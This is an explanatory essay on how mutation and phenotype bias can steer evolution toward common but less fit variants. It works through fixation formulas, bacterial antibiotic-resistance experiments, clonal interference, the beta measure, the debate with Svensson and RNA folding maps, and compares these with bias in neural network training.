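# When Phenotype Bias Overrides Natural Selection, in Populations and in Neural Network Training

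## How a common phenotype can compete with a fitter one

Natural selection spreads the traits of individuals that leave more offspring than their rivals, but it can act only on variants that already exist. New variants come from mutation, and in many biological systems random mutation produces some traits thousands or millions of times more often than others. Biologists call this imbalance phenotype bias. Under certain conditions it determines what evolves, even where a rarer trait would have let its bearers reproduce faster. Researchers have proposed that something similar happens when artificial neural networks are trained, because some network behaviours are much easier to find at random than others.

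For much of the twentieth century, evolutionary theorists assumed that a population already held plenty of variants, that selection shifted their proportions, and that mutation was at most a weak pressure (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023, *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*). Comparisons of protein sequences then suggested that species diverge by single substitutions, each of which began as one mutation in one individual. This led to models in which a mutation first arises and then spreads. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling evolution using the probability of fixation*, date the first such model to 1969.

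### A toy map

A genotype is the inherited sequence that an organism or molecule carries, and a phenotype is the trait that the sequence produces, such as a molecule's shape or an enzyme's activity. Mutation changes genotypes, while selection acts on phenotypes. The genotype-phenotype map assigns a phenotype to every genotype. A sequence with L positions and K possible letters at each has K^L possible versions. There are usually far fewer phenotypes, so many genotypes share the same one.

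An invented map with three positions and ten possible letters at each has 1,000 genotypes. Of these, 900 give phenotype A, one gives phenotype B, and 99 give phenotype C. The three phenotypes are scattered at random over the sequences. Every member of the population starts with C. A is slightly fitter than C, and B is much fitter than A.

Phenotype frequency, F, is the share of all genotypes that produce a given phenotype. It is 0.9 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.099 for C. A population on C, however, can mutate only to sequences one letter away from its own, and each genotype has 27 such neighbours (nine other letters at each of three positions). How often the population produces A or B therefore depends on the transition probability, φ, which is the average chance that one mutation turns the current phenotype into a given other one. Since the toy map is random, φ is close to F, about 0.9 from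 C to A and 0.001 from C to B. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, found the same near-equality when they simulated a random map with about 16.8 million genotypes and 58 phenotypes. The remaining tenth or so of mutations lead from one C genotype to another, and this share is called the robustness of C.

In real maps, such as the one from RNA sequences to folded shapes, frequencies span many orders of magnitude, and φ can differ greatly from F because similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) lists phenotype bias among the properties that very different genotype-phenotype maps share. It also notes that robustness grows with the logarithm of frequency, so rare phenotypes in real maps are much more robust than they would be if phenotypes were assigned to genotypes at random.

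### The chance that a new mutant spreads

A new variant starts as one individual in a population of constant size N. We assume the population is haploid, meaning each individual carries one copy of its genes, as bacteria do. The selection coefficient, s, is the relative reproductive advantage of the new type over the current one, so with s = 0.01 the new type leaves 1% more offspring on average. Fixation is the spread of a variant until every member of the population carries it.

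In the Wright-Fisher model, a standard model of reproduction, N offspring replace the whole population each generation, and each offspring gets its parent by a random draw weighted by fitness. An individual with an advantage can still leave no offspring at all. Genetic drift is this chance change in the make-up of a population, and it is stronger the smaller the population. Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, give the probability that one new mutant reaches fixation under this model:

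P_fix = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)), and P_fix = 1/N when s = 0

The formula is an approximation for large N and small s. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, explains the value 1/N without calculus. Suppose that all N individuals are distinguishable and equally fit. Lineages die out one by one until only one remains. Because the individuals are equally fit, each has the same chance, 1/N, of being the ancestor of the entire future population.

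When s is small but still much larger than 1/N, the denominator is almost 1 and the numerator is almost 2s, so a beneficial mutant fixes with a probability of about 2s. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane first derived this result. Drift therefore eliminates about 96 of every 100 mutants with a 2% advantage. The numbers for a population of 1,000 are as follows.

| Advantage s | N × s | P_fix from the formula | Approximation 2s |
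|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0023 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0198 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1813 | 0.2 |

A mutant with an advantage well below 1/N has almost the same chance of fixation as a neutral one. For large advantages, 2s is too high, and even the full formula gives a slight overestimate. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) gives an exact value of 0.1761 for s = 0.1 and N = 1,000.

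The factor of 2 comes from the Wright-Fisher model. In the Moran model, where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, the fixation probability is about s. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule, which is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. A species therefore loses even more of its beneficial mutants when a few lucky parents produce most of the young.

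### Arrival comes first

A phenotype has to arise before it can spread. Let μ be the mutation rate per site per generation. Each generation then contains about N × L × μ new mutants, the mutation supply per genome, and a share φ of them have the phenotype in question. Multiplying by the chance of fixation gives the rate at which successful mutants appear:

rate = N × L × μ × φ × P_fix

Suppose that in the toy map N = 1,000, L = 3, μ is one in a million, and the advantage over C is 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B. A mutant with phenotype A then appears about once in 370 generations, and a mutant with phenotype B about once in 333,000. Most of these mutants disappear through drift. An A mutant that goes on to fix appears on average every 19,000 generations, compared with every 1.8 million for B. Phenotype A is 900 times as frequent among new mutants, but a B mutant is about nine times as likely to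 fix, so mutants that go on to fix appear nearly 100 times as often for A as for B.

Making B fitter does not reverse this order at such a low mutation supply. A probability of fixation cannot exceed 1, and A's is already 0.0198, so B can be at most about 50 times as likely as A to fix once it appears. But A appears 900 times as often. A fitness advantage can therefore make only a limited difference here, while the frequencies of two phenotypes can differ by any factor.

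These rates are averages over the 99 genotypes that give C, but only about three of the 99 have the B genotype as a neighbour. A population on any other C genotype cannot produce B in one mutation. It would first have to reach one of those three through neutral mutations that fix by chance. Even from those three, about 23 neighbours give A and only one gives B, and A fixes first roughly seven times in ten.

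However, A's success in the toy map isn't permanent. About one in a thousand mutations from A also leads to B, which is still some 9% fitter, so B takes over given enough time. Bias settles the outcome for good only if B can't be reached from A, or if conditions change before B appears. Schaper and Louis compare the time a phenotype needs to appear with the time for which the environment keeps favouring it. If the environment changes before the phenotype appears, its fitness advantage has no effect.

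Three biological conditions can help a common phenotype compete with a fitter one. First, new mutations may be so rare that one beneficial mutant fixes before the next appears, which biologists call the mutation-limited regime. Second, the population may be so small, or selection so weak, that s is not much larger than 1/N and drift strongly affects which mutants spread. Third, the mutation rate may be so high that the descendants of a fit but fragile type keep mutating away from it, so robustness to mutation matters as well as the rate of reproduction.

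### Weights, functions and training

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The weights are adjustable numbers that control how strongly one unit affects another. With the weights fixed, the network computes one function, which gives one output for every possible input. A researcher can write out the whole function for a very small network. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) used networks with seven inputs, each either 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input patterns, so a function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38.

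Training starts from random weights and a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct outputs. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and it is typically zero when they match. Most training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm picks a small random batch of training examples, calculates how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

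new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

The learning rate sets the step size. The method is stochastic (partly random) because each batch gives a somewhat different gradient than the full training set would.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) formally defines the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function the network computes. Like its counterpart, the genotype-phenotype map, it is many-to-one. The function prior, P(f), is the probability that the network computes a function f when its weights are drawn at random from the distribution used to initialize training. It corresponds to phenotype frequency. Zhang and colleagues estimated P(f) by drawing 100 million random settings of their small network's weights, which was feasible only because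 a small set of functions comes up far more often than the average one.

Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit their training data. Many functions then give the right answer on every training example and disagree only on other inputs. Two such functions have different losses only if the training set gains a distinguishing example, one on which they give different answers. A useful baseline is the random interpolator, a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, because its behaviour depends on the parameter-function map and the data, not on SGD.

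### How good is the match?

It seems natural to match weights with genotype, function with phenotype, P(f) with F, and low loss with high fitness, and Zhang and colleagues propose this more or less directly. They argue that if values of P(f) differ by many orders of magnitude, the basins of the functions (the sets of starting weights from which SGD ends at each one) should differ in size roughly in proportion. They relate this to the "arrival of the frequent", Schaper and Louis's name for a common phenotype fixing because a fitter, rarer one has not yet appeared. Ard Louis is an author of both papers, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

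Other papers draw the correspondence differently. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) also maps the genotype to the weights, but it maps the phenotype to the states of the neurons. Those states change with every input, so it is not obvious what a phenotype's frequency would be. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) locates the variation in the random initial weights, from which gradient descent selects, and describes no mechanism that renews it later. If that is right, a network gets all its variants at the start of training, whereas a population gets new ones in every generation.

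The 900-to-1 lead of A in the toy map depends on mutation being independent of fitness, whereas an SGD step follows the gradient of the loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which treats loss as negative fitness, considers this objection and concludes that a general concept of cumulative selection can include biased search with little harm. That seems fair for a general concept but less convincing for phenotype bias, because a gradient that points towards a rare function could cancel much of the disadvantage of being rarely found. SGD also normally trains one network at a time, so N and fixation by competition have no obvious counterparts. Noise from random batches might play the role of drift, but this is uncertain.

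The most important gap in the comparison probably concerns fitness. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, a function that gets any training example wrong has probability zero, so P(f) ranks only functions that fit the data equally well. In biological terms, bias then acts among equally fit phenotypes, so selection does not oppose it. To reproduce the toy map's result, training would have to settle on a function even though another had a lower loss. Whether it does so may depend on the learning rate, the quantity of data and how often training produces the better behaviour, so the match is a hypothesis to test case by case.

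## Antibiotic resistance in bacteria: when new mutations are scarce

The claim that a mutation that arises often can spread instead of a fitter but rarer one contradicts an argument in population genetics that J. B. S. Haldane and Ronald Fisher developed between 1927 and 1933. For decades, biologists used that argument to reject the idea that biases in the production of variants could influence the direction of evolution. Antibiotic resistance in bacteria is a good test because a single mutation is often enough to cause it, and a laboratory can run hundreds of populations side by side.

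### Mutation as a weak pressure

Haldane and Fisher treated mutation and selection as two pressures on the share of a population that carries a variant. Suppose that a fraction q of a haploid population carries a harmful variant. Its carriers have a disadvantage s, and mutation turns the normal type into the harmful one at a rate μ per generation. Each generation, mutation adds about μ(1 − q) to the fraction, and selection removes about s × q × (1 − q). The two changes cancel when

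q = μ / s

Biologists call this equilibrium mutation-selection balance. With μ at one in a million and s = 0.01, the harmful variant settles at one individual in 10,000. Making the mutation a hundred times more frequent raises this only to one in 100. Mutation can spread the variant through the whole population only if μ exceeds s, which requires an abnormally high mutation rate or almost no selection. Even without selection, a mutation rate of one in a million per generation takes about 700,000 generations to convert half the population.

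*Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, by Cano, Couce and colleagues, lists leading evolutionists who relied on this calculation over the years, up to Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote in 2002 that low mutation rates "sound the death-knell of internalism". Internalism is the view that the direction of evolution comes partly from within organisms, through the kinds of variants they tend to produce.

The algebra is correct for a population in which both types already exist. Selection multiplies a variant's frequency, so it cannot increase a frequency of zero. Only a mutation can raise the frequency from 0 to 1/N, which is one individual in a population of N. If evolution depends on a mutation that has not yet occurred, the mutation rate matters in a way that the balance between pressures does not capture.

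### Rate of origin times chance of fixation

Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus published this reply in 2001. Consider a population in which everyone has the same type, with two beneficial changes available, j and k. Let μ_j be the rate at which one individual mutates to j, so that N × μ_j new j mutants appear per generation. The rate at which the population evolves to j is then

R_j = N × μ_j × P_fix(j)

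In the toy map, the mutation supply per genome times φ gave the number of new mutants of a kind. Here a single number, μ_j, covers the rate of one specific change. Dividing the rates for j and k cancels the population size:

R_j / R_k = (μ_j / μ_k) × (P_fix(j) / P_fix(k))

The odds of one change over another are therefore the ratio of their mutation rates times the ratio of their fixation probabilities. The formula doesn't compare mutation rates with selection coefficients, so a bias in mutation can affect the outcome even if every mutation rate is tiny and selection is strong.

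Suppose that in a population of 100,000 bacteria, a common change arises at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per individual per generation and gives a 1% advantage. A rare change arises 1,000 times less often, at 10⁻¹¹, and gives a 5% advantage. Under the approximation P_fix ≈ 2s, the rare mutant is five times as likely to fix once it appears, so the odds are 1,000 / 5, or 200 to 1, in favour of the common change. The fuller formula gives a P_fix of 0.0198 for the common change and 0.0952 for the rare one, so the odds are 208 to 1.

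This means that a common mutant destined to fix appears about every 50,000 generations and a rare one about every 10.5 million. The common type takes about 2,300 generations to spread, and the chance that a successful rare mutant appears in that time is about one in 5,000. The common type fixes first in more than 99 populations out of 100. If both types had already been present in large numbers, the 5% type would have won every time, as Haldane and Fisher's reasoning implies.

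The same reasoning applies whether the bias comes from the chemistry of DNA copying or from the genotype-phenotype map. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter codons, each of which stands for an amino acid. Cano and colleagues point out in their 2023 review that, of the single-letter changes to ATG, the codon for methionine, one produces a codon for valine, two produce codons for leucine, and three produce codons for isoleucine. Even if every letter mutated at the same rate, isoleucine would arise three times as often as valine. This threefold difference has the same effect on evolution as a threefold difference in mutation rates, so experiments on mutation rates can serve as evidence about phenotype bias.

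### Rifampicin: which mutations won

The antibiotic rifampicin blocks RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Mutations in *rpoB*, the gene for the enzyme's main subunit, can make a bacterium resistant. In *Diminishing returns from beneficial mutations and pervasive epistasis shape the fitness landscape* (2010), MacLean, Perron and Gardner gave rifampicin to populations of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. They started from three genotypes that differed considerably in fitness and isolated the first beneficial mutation that selection fixed.

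Across 284 cultures, 35 different *rpoB* mutations arose, many of them repeatedly. The selection coefficients of the 35 resistant variants ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Mutation rates, measured for 11 of the variants, varied 30-fold.

Advantages that large require the full formula for P_fix, which gives fixation probabilities from 0.45 to 0.83, less than a two-fold difference. An exact calculation for the same model gives 0.42 to 0.77, almost the same ratio. The origin-fixation formula therefore predicts that mutation rates should matter much more than fitness differences here, and they did. Cano and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the two mutations that won most often were in the middle of the fitness range. How often a mutation won rose roughly in proportion to its mutation rate. Mutation rate and selection coefficient were uncorrelated, so higher fitness does not explain why mutations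 with higher rates won more often.

Selection was very strong in this experiment, which probably increased the influence of mutation bias. MacLean and Buckling (2009), in *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found that many resistance mutations have large benefits when the unmutated strain does badly under the drug. Almost any such mutant has a good chance of spreading once it appears. A ninefold difference in the selection coefficient s affects mutants' relative chances of spreading much less between 0.1 and 0.9 than between 0.001 and 0.009, because a probability cannot rise above 1.

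The comparison's weakness is that it rests on only 11 measured mutation rates, and Cano and colleagues know of no other comparable dataset. Other experiments, with coarser measurements, support the same conclusion. Rokyta and colleagues adapted 20 replicate populations of φX174, a virus that infects bacteria. The most frequent winning mutation arose six times but was only the fourth fittest. Sackman and colleagues repeated the protocol with three more viruses, and the most frequent winning mutation was not the fittest in any of them.

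Much of the remaining evidence concerns a well-known bias toward transitions, which are mutations that swap the chemically similar DNA letters A and G, or C and T. Any other swap is a transversion. There are twice as many possible transversions as transitions, so unbiased mutation would produce one transition for every two transversions. In many species, transitions occur at two to four times the rate this implies. In *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) collected adaptive changes that had evolved more than once. They counted 304 transitions and 83 transversions in laboratory experiments, and 132 and 99 in nature.

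Transitions outnumber transversions among some resistance mutations in *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, even when both produce the same protein. One transition and two transversions turn the methionine codon into a codon for isoleucine. Because the resulting protein is identical, selection on the protein cannot favour the transition, as it might elsewhere if transitions change proteins less. Equal mutation rates would give one transition for every two transversions, but Payne and colleagues found 88 transitions to 49 transversions among such changes in one set of resistance mutations and 96 to 39 in another.

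### Experiments that change the mutation bias

Those results are correlations, apart from the methionine case. A more direct test is to alter the bias and see whether the outcome of evolution changes.

In 2015, Couce and colleagues exposed 192 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to rising concentrations of the antibiotic cefotaxime. Some populations descended from a normal strain and others from mutators, strains with a higher mutation rate because of a defect in DNA repair. Mutators without a working *mutH* gene mostly produce transitions, while those without a working *mutT* gene mostly produce A:T to C:G transversions. In *ftsI*, the gene with most of the resistance mutations, the mutator populations evolved the kinds of mutation that their defect favoured.

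A broken repair gene raises the mutation rate as well as changing the bias, so comparing a mutator with the normal strain mixes two effects. Comparing the two mutators with each other avoids most of this problem. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) reports rates for the same two gene defects in a laboratory strain of *E. coli*: 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per site per generation without *mutH* and 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ without *mutT*, both more than 200 times the normal rate. If Couce's strains were similar, their mutation supplies were nearly equal, and the difference in outcome came from the kinds of mutations they produced.

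Horton and colleagues (2021) made a much smaller intervention in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a soil bacterium. They used two strains that adapt differently to a loss of motility. In one strain, the same single-letter change in the gene *ntrB* accounted for more than 95% of cases, while the other adapted through mutations in various genes. Horton and colleagues suspected a mutational hotspot, a position that mutates at a much higher rate than the genome average, so they altered nearby letters without changing the protein, building the hotspot in one strain and removing it from the other. The strain that gained the hotspot then relied on the *ntrB* change, and the one that lost it no longer did.

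This is probably the cleanest experiment in the literature. The engineered changes were silent at the protein level, so it is hard to explain the swap by differences in fitness. The result is less general, however, because most beneficial mutations do not occur at hotspots.

Sane and colleagues instead asked how bias affects the supply of good mutations. Normal *E. coli* is biased toward transitions, which make up about 54% of its single-letter mutations, compared with 33% without bias. By deleting repair genes, the team created strains whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. They then moved randomly chosen colonies to fresh plates, which gives selection little chance to act. For each strain, they collected about 100 cells, each with a single mutation, and measured how the mutation affected growth in two environments.

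Strains that reversed the old bias had the highest share of beneficial mutations, and strains that strengthened it had up to ten times fewer. This is probably because a lineage with a long-standing transition bias has already sampled and fixed most of the beneficial transitions, while many beneficial transversions remain unsampled. This suggests that a bias can help a common class of mutations for only a limited time, because the class gradually runs out of improvements. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes the result as direct support for the prediction that a shift in bias can redirect adaptation. That claim goes slightly beyond the experiment, which measured which beneficial mutations were available but did not let the strains compete or adapt.

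The total mutation rate and the mutation bias can also act together. *E. coli* without the gene *nudJ* mutates less often than normal and produces a different mix of mutations. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* (2025) reports that both changes limit its ability to adapt to rifampicin.

### Clonal interference

The origin-fixation formula holds in the mutation-limited regime. In a larger population, or with a higher mutation rate, several beneficial mutants are present at the same time. Bacteria mostly reproduce without mixing their genes, so beneficial mutations in separate cells cannot easily combine, and the lineages carrying them compete until one displaces the other. Biologists call this clonal interference, and it gives a fitter mutant a chance to win even if it arises later.

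The earlier example shows where this begins if we vary the population size and keep the two changes, their mutation rates and their advantages the same. The last column is an approximation that ignores double mutants.

| Population size | New common mutants per generation | New rare mutants per generation | Populations in which the common type wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | about 99.5% |
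| 10 million | 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 98% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.01 | about 30% |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 1 | almost none |

In a population of one billion cells, the common type needs about 1,300 generations to reach half the population. In that time, an average of 1.25 rare mutants appear and survive drift, and any one of them will outgrow the common type. In a population of 100 billion, rare mutants appear every generation. Although mutation produces the common type 1,000 times as often, the rare mutants' descendants outnumber it after about 210 generations, when it is still only one cell in 140,000.

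The common type loses its advantage when the rare type's mutants become plentiful enough for one to succeed during the common type's sweep. It still has the advantage in the second row, where one of its own mutants already appears every ten generations. If the rare change were a million times less frequent than the common one, instead of a thousand times, the population would have to be roughly a thousand times larger before the fitter type usually won. Larger biases should therefore survive in larger populations, at least in this simple model.

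Pepin and Wichman (2008), in *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*, observed clonal interference by sequencing individual viruses from evolving populations of φX174. Midway through one population's evolution, six of ten sequenced viruses carried a mutation at position 878 of the genome and two carried one at position 1611. At the end, all ten sequenced viruses carried the 1611 mutation and none carried the 878 mutation, although the sequencing and earlier experiments suggested that both were beneficial.

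Pepin and Wichman kept some populations in a medium high in calcium chloride and others in a medium low in it. They found competing genotypes in most of the high-calcium populations and in none of the low-calcium ones, even though population sizes and rates of adaptation were similar. Adaptive mutations in the low-calcium medium were confined to one part of one gene, which suggests that fewer beneficial mutations were available there. Whether mutants interfere with each other thus depends on the number of available beneficial mutations as well as on population size.

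### Measuring the influence of mutation with β

Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, condensed the influence of mutation into one number, β. They counted how often each codon changed into a codon for each other amino acid during adaptation and modelled the expected count as

expected count ∝ codon frequency × (mutation rate)^β

Codon frequency is the share of the species' codons that are of the starting kind. If β = 1, a mutation that arises twice as often contributes twice as many adaptive changes. If β = 0.5, it contributes about 1.4 times as many, and if β = 0, its mutation rate has no effect. The formula leaves out the benefit of each change, so the model measures how well mutation rates alone predict the pattern of outcomes.

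The 2022 study simulated populations with a gene of 500 codons to see when β falls. Some mutations in the gene were beneficial and others harmful, with varying effects, and each run ended when the first sequence fixed. β was close to 1 when the mutation supply Nμ was about 10⁻⁴, and it fell towards zero as Nμ rose, mostly between 0.01 and 1. The study used the simulation program SLiM, which takes mutation rates per site, so Nμ here should mean the supply per site. If so, the whole gene of 1,500 sites receives about 0.15 mutations per generation when Nμ is 10⁻⁴, and between 15 and 1,500 over the range where β falls most.

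Real bacteria can fall on either side of this range. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* (Horton and Taylor, 2023) gives a mutation rate for *P. aeruginosa* of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per site per generation. At that rate, Nμ per site reaches 0.01 at about 100 million cells and 1 at about 11 billion. A laboratory flask can hold billions of cells, but repeatedly transferring a small sample to a fresh flask lowers the effective population size considerably. The thresholds also depend on how many beneficial mutations exist and how much their benefits differ, so they are a rough guide for any particular infection or experiment.

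Cano and colleagues also estimated β from real adaptive changes in baker's yeast and *E. coli* evolved in the laboratory, and in drug-resistant *M. tuberculosis* from patients.

| Species | Adaptive changes | Range of mutation rates | β (95% confidence interval) | Correlation of predicted with observed counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 713 | 5.6-fold | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.21) | 0.68 |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 4.7-fold | 0.98 (0.71 to 1.25) | 0.41 |
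| *M. tuberculosis* | 4,413 | 14.7-fold | 0.85 (0.31 to 1.37) | 0.16 |

All three values of β are compatible with 1 and not with 0. The last column shows that β does not measure the share of evolution that mutation explains. In *M. tuberculosis*, mutation rates have a roughly proportional influence on average, yet a model built on them predicts individual outcomes badly. Only a few mutations give resistance to a particular drug. One of them, a change from serine to threonine in the gene *katG*, appears 445 times in the data, which six average mutation rates could not have predicted.

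Some of the changes in yeast and *E. coli* may not be adaptive. A neutral mutation can reach high frequency if it is in a cell that also carries a beneficial one, and such hitchhikers would reflect the mutation rates because they arise by mutation. Cano and colleagues estimated that hitchhikers make up about 24% of the yeast changes and 13% of the *E. coli* changes. They calculated that these shares would have to be about 65% and 44% to make the effect statistically insignificant.

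β is near 1 in yeast and *E. coli*, which is surprising because both often experience clonal interference in laboratory evolution. The number of beneficial mutations in each class may partly explain this. Suppose the common class has unlimited possible beneficial mutations, with the same spread of benefits as the rare class. Competition then favours the fittest mutants, but the common class also produces proportionally more of them. The 2023 review shows this mathematically for a genome with infinitely many sites, where bias keeps its influence at any mutation supply. Bias loses its influence when there are so few possible beneficial mutations that the population produces all of them, as in the four-row example above. This may be why a class-level measure such as β stays high even though the fitter of two particular mutants wins when they compete.

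The largest test so far is a preprint, *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases* (Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2025), which uses 5,488 adaptive changes from 14 species. In these data, species with a stronger bias towards some type of mutation also adapted through that type more often, with β at 0.82 for transitions against transversions and 0.71 for all six types of single-letter change. The confidence interval for 0.71 runs from 0.63 to 0.83, so the influence is strong but probably somewhat less than proportional. The median species contributed only 37 adaptive changes, but leaving out any one species did not alter the main result.

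### Svensson's objections

The evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson does not accept this account. In a 2022 commentary, he wrote that "mutation bias is unlikely to overpower selection" and that there is no convincing evidence that mutation rates alone strongly influence adaptive evolution. In their reply, Cano and colleagues count six conditions that he attaches to the theory: small populations, weak selection, high mutation rates, a vanishingly small mutation supply, genetic drift, and reciprocal sign epistasis. The last means that each of two mutations switches between helpful and harmful depending on whether the other is present, so a population that has acquired one may be unable to add the other.

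The reply rejects all six as requirements. It notes, for example, that Svensson's requirement of small populations comes from comments on a model in which drift fixes slightly harmful mutations. The theory of arrival bias involves no such mutations. Epistasis cannot be necessary either, because models of a single adaptive step assume nothing about how mutations combine. High mutation rates are not required, because both the formula and the simulations show that bias has its full effect when mutation is rare.

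Svensson listed several of his conditions as alternatives, so his claim requires only that at least one of them hold in each case. The worked example is evidence against even this weaker claim. With N = 100,000 and s = 0.01, Ns is 1,000, so drift does not obscure the difference between a beneficial mutation and a neutral one. Both mutation rates are very low, and the two mutations need not interact. The more common mutation still wins in more than 99% of populations.

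However, the condition about population size is partly right, and the dispute comes partly from two meanings of "small". A population can be small compared with 1/s, so that drift overwhelms selection, or small compared with 1/μ, so that new mutations are scarce. Mutation bias does not require the first kind of smallness, but it does require something like the second when the choice is between a few specific mutations, and many microbial populations are too large to meet that condition. The reply fairly points to effects well outside the strict origin-fixation regime, but in the 2022 simulations it relies on, β approaches zero when mutation supply is high.

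Svensson also mentions standing variation, meaning variants already present when the environment changes. This is probably his better objection, because if several beneficial variants are each numerous enough to escape random loss, the fittest usually outcompetes the others.

Cano and colleagues concede this in their 2023 review. They argue that mutation then acts one step earlier, by determining which variants are present and how common they are. That is plausible, but none of the bacterial experiments described here tests it, because they all start from nearly uniform populations and rely on new mutations.

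The defenders have the better case on the word "overpower". They write in their reply, "Mutation samples from the possible, selection from the actual." If the fitter mutant never appeared, selection could not favor it, so selection was not overpowered. They also don't claim that mutation acts alone, since the formula includes P_fix alongside the mutation rate and every winning mutation in the rifampicin experiment was beneficial.

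The defenders are a fairly small, overlapping group, and the reply shares authors with the β study and the cefotaxime experiment. But other groups ran the rifampicin, hotspot and *E. coli* repair-gene experiments, so the evidence does not depend on one circle of collaborators.

### How large the biases are

The biases measured in these tests are modest. Mutation rates differed 30-fold among the 11 rifampicin mutations and at most 14.7-fold among the types of change in the three β datasets. The ratio of transitions to transversions varies about 10-fold across the 14 species. Horton and Taylor report that the efficiency of one DNA repair system in *E. coli* varies about 43-fold with the neighbouring DNA letters. Biases at individual hotspots can be far larger, but the evidence for a proportional effect comes from these smaller differences.

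The 1,000-fold advantage in the worked example is therefore an extrapolation. The experiments support the mechanism, in which a less fit mutant can win by arriving earlier, and rough proportionality over a range of tens. They do not show that the effect stays proportional for biases of a million-fold or more, such as the one between common and rare RNA shapes. Nothing in the formula implies that proportionality stops, but when a fitter type takes a million times longer to appear, there is also much more time for the environment to change or for other mutations to intervene.

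Bacteria and other microbes may allow a test at intermediate scales. Some amino acid changes require two or three neighbouring DNA letters to mutate at once. In organisms with a cell nucleus, such events are, in total, about 100 to 1,000 times rarer than single-letter mutations. Researchers have found some of these multi-letter mutations among the resistance mutations of *M. tuberculosis*. Comparing how often they spread with how large their fitness advantage is would extend the rifampicin result by one or two orders of magnitude.

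## RNA structures: when frequencies differ by many orders of magnitude

Most of the mutation biases in the bacterial experiments were smaller than fiftyfold, but phenotype frequencies can differ by factors of billions. Researchers study differences that large by simulating evolution on genotype-phenotype maps that a computer can work out completely. RNA folding is one of the best-studied of these maps.

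RNA is a chain of chemical letters, each G, C, U or A. The chain folds back on itself because some letters pair with others, and the pattern of pairs is its secondary structure. Software can predict this structure from the sequence by looking for the lowest-energy fold, so the sequence can serve as the genotype and the structure as the phenotype. Schaper and Louis predicted the structure of every 20-letter strand. The roughly 1.1 trillion strands fold into only 11,219 structures, and a small fraction of those structures accounts for most of the strands.

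### How long a phenotype takes to appear

Suppose every individual has the same phenotype, q, and all other phenotypes are lethal. Mutation keeps producing other phenotypes, but each lasts only one generation. Schaper and Louis calculated how long it takes for a given phenotype, p, to first appear.

As in the toy map, the population produces about N × L × μ × φ mutants with phenotype p per generation, where μ is the mutation rate per site. If they arise independently, the chance that none has appeared after t generations is e^(−NLμφt). The median discovery time, T, is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

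T = ln 2 / (N × L × μ × φ)

With 1,000 individuals, 12 sites and μ = 0.01, the population produces 120 mutants per generation. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.69) by 120φ gives about 580 generations for a phenotype with a φ of one in 100,000 to appear, and about 58,000 for one with a φ of one in ten million.

Because φ is an average over all the genotypes that produce q, the formula works only if the population carries many different genotypes, whose neighbours together are typical of those of the whole set. This holds when the mutation supply per genome, NLμ, is well above 1. When it is well below 1, nearly all individuals have the same genotype at any given time, and many new mutants repeat earlier ones.

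A uniform population moves to a new sequence when a neutral mutant, one that still has phenotype q, spreads to everyone by drift. If ρ is the robustness of q, about NLμρ neutral mutants arise per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. N cancels, so the population moves about once every 1/(Lμρ) generations. Between moves, it keeps producing the 3L neighbours of its current sequence (three other letters at each site), and any particular neighbour arises about once every 3/(Nμ) generations. Dividing the first time by the second gives the average number of times that each neighbour arises before the population moves on:

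M = N / (3Lρ)

If N is much larger than 3Lρ, every neighbour arises many times, and the repeats discover nothing new. To find anything else, the population has to move. An average sequence has 3Lφ neighbours with phenotype p. For a rare phenotype this number is far below 1, so the population has to visit about 1/(3Lφ) sequences before it reaches one that borders on p. Each visit lasts about 1/(Lμρ) generations, and the median discovery time becomes

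T = ln 2 / (3Lρ × L × μ × φ)

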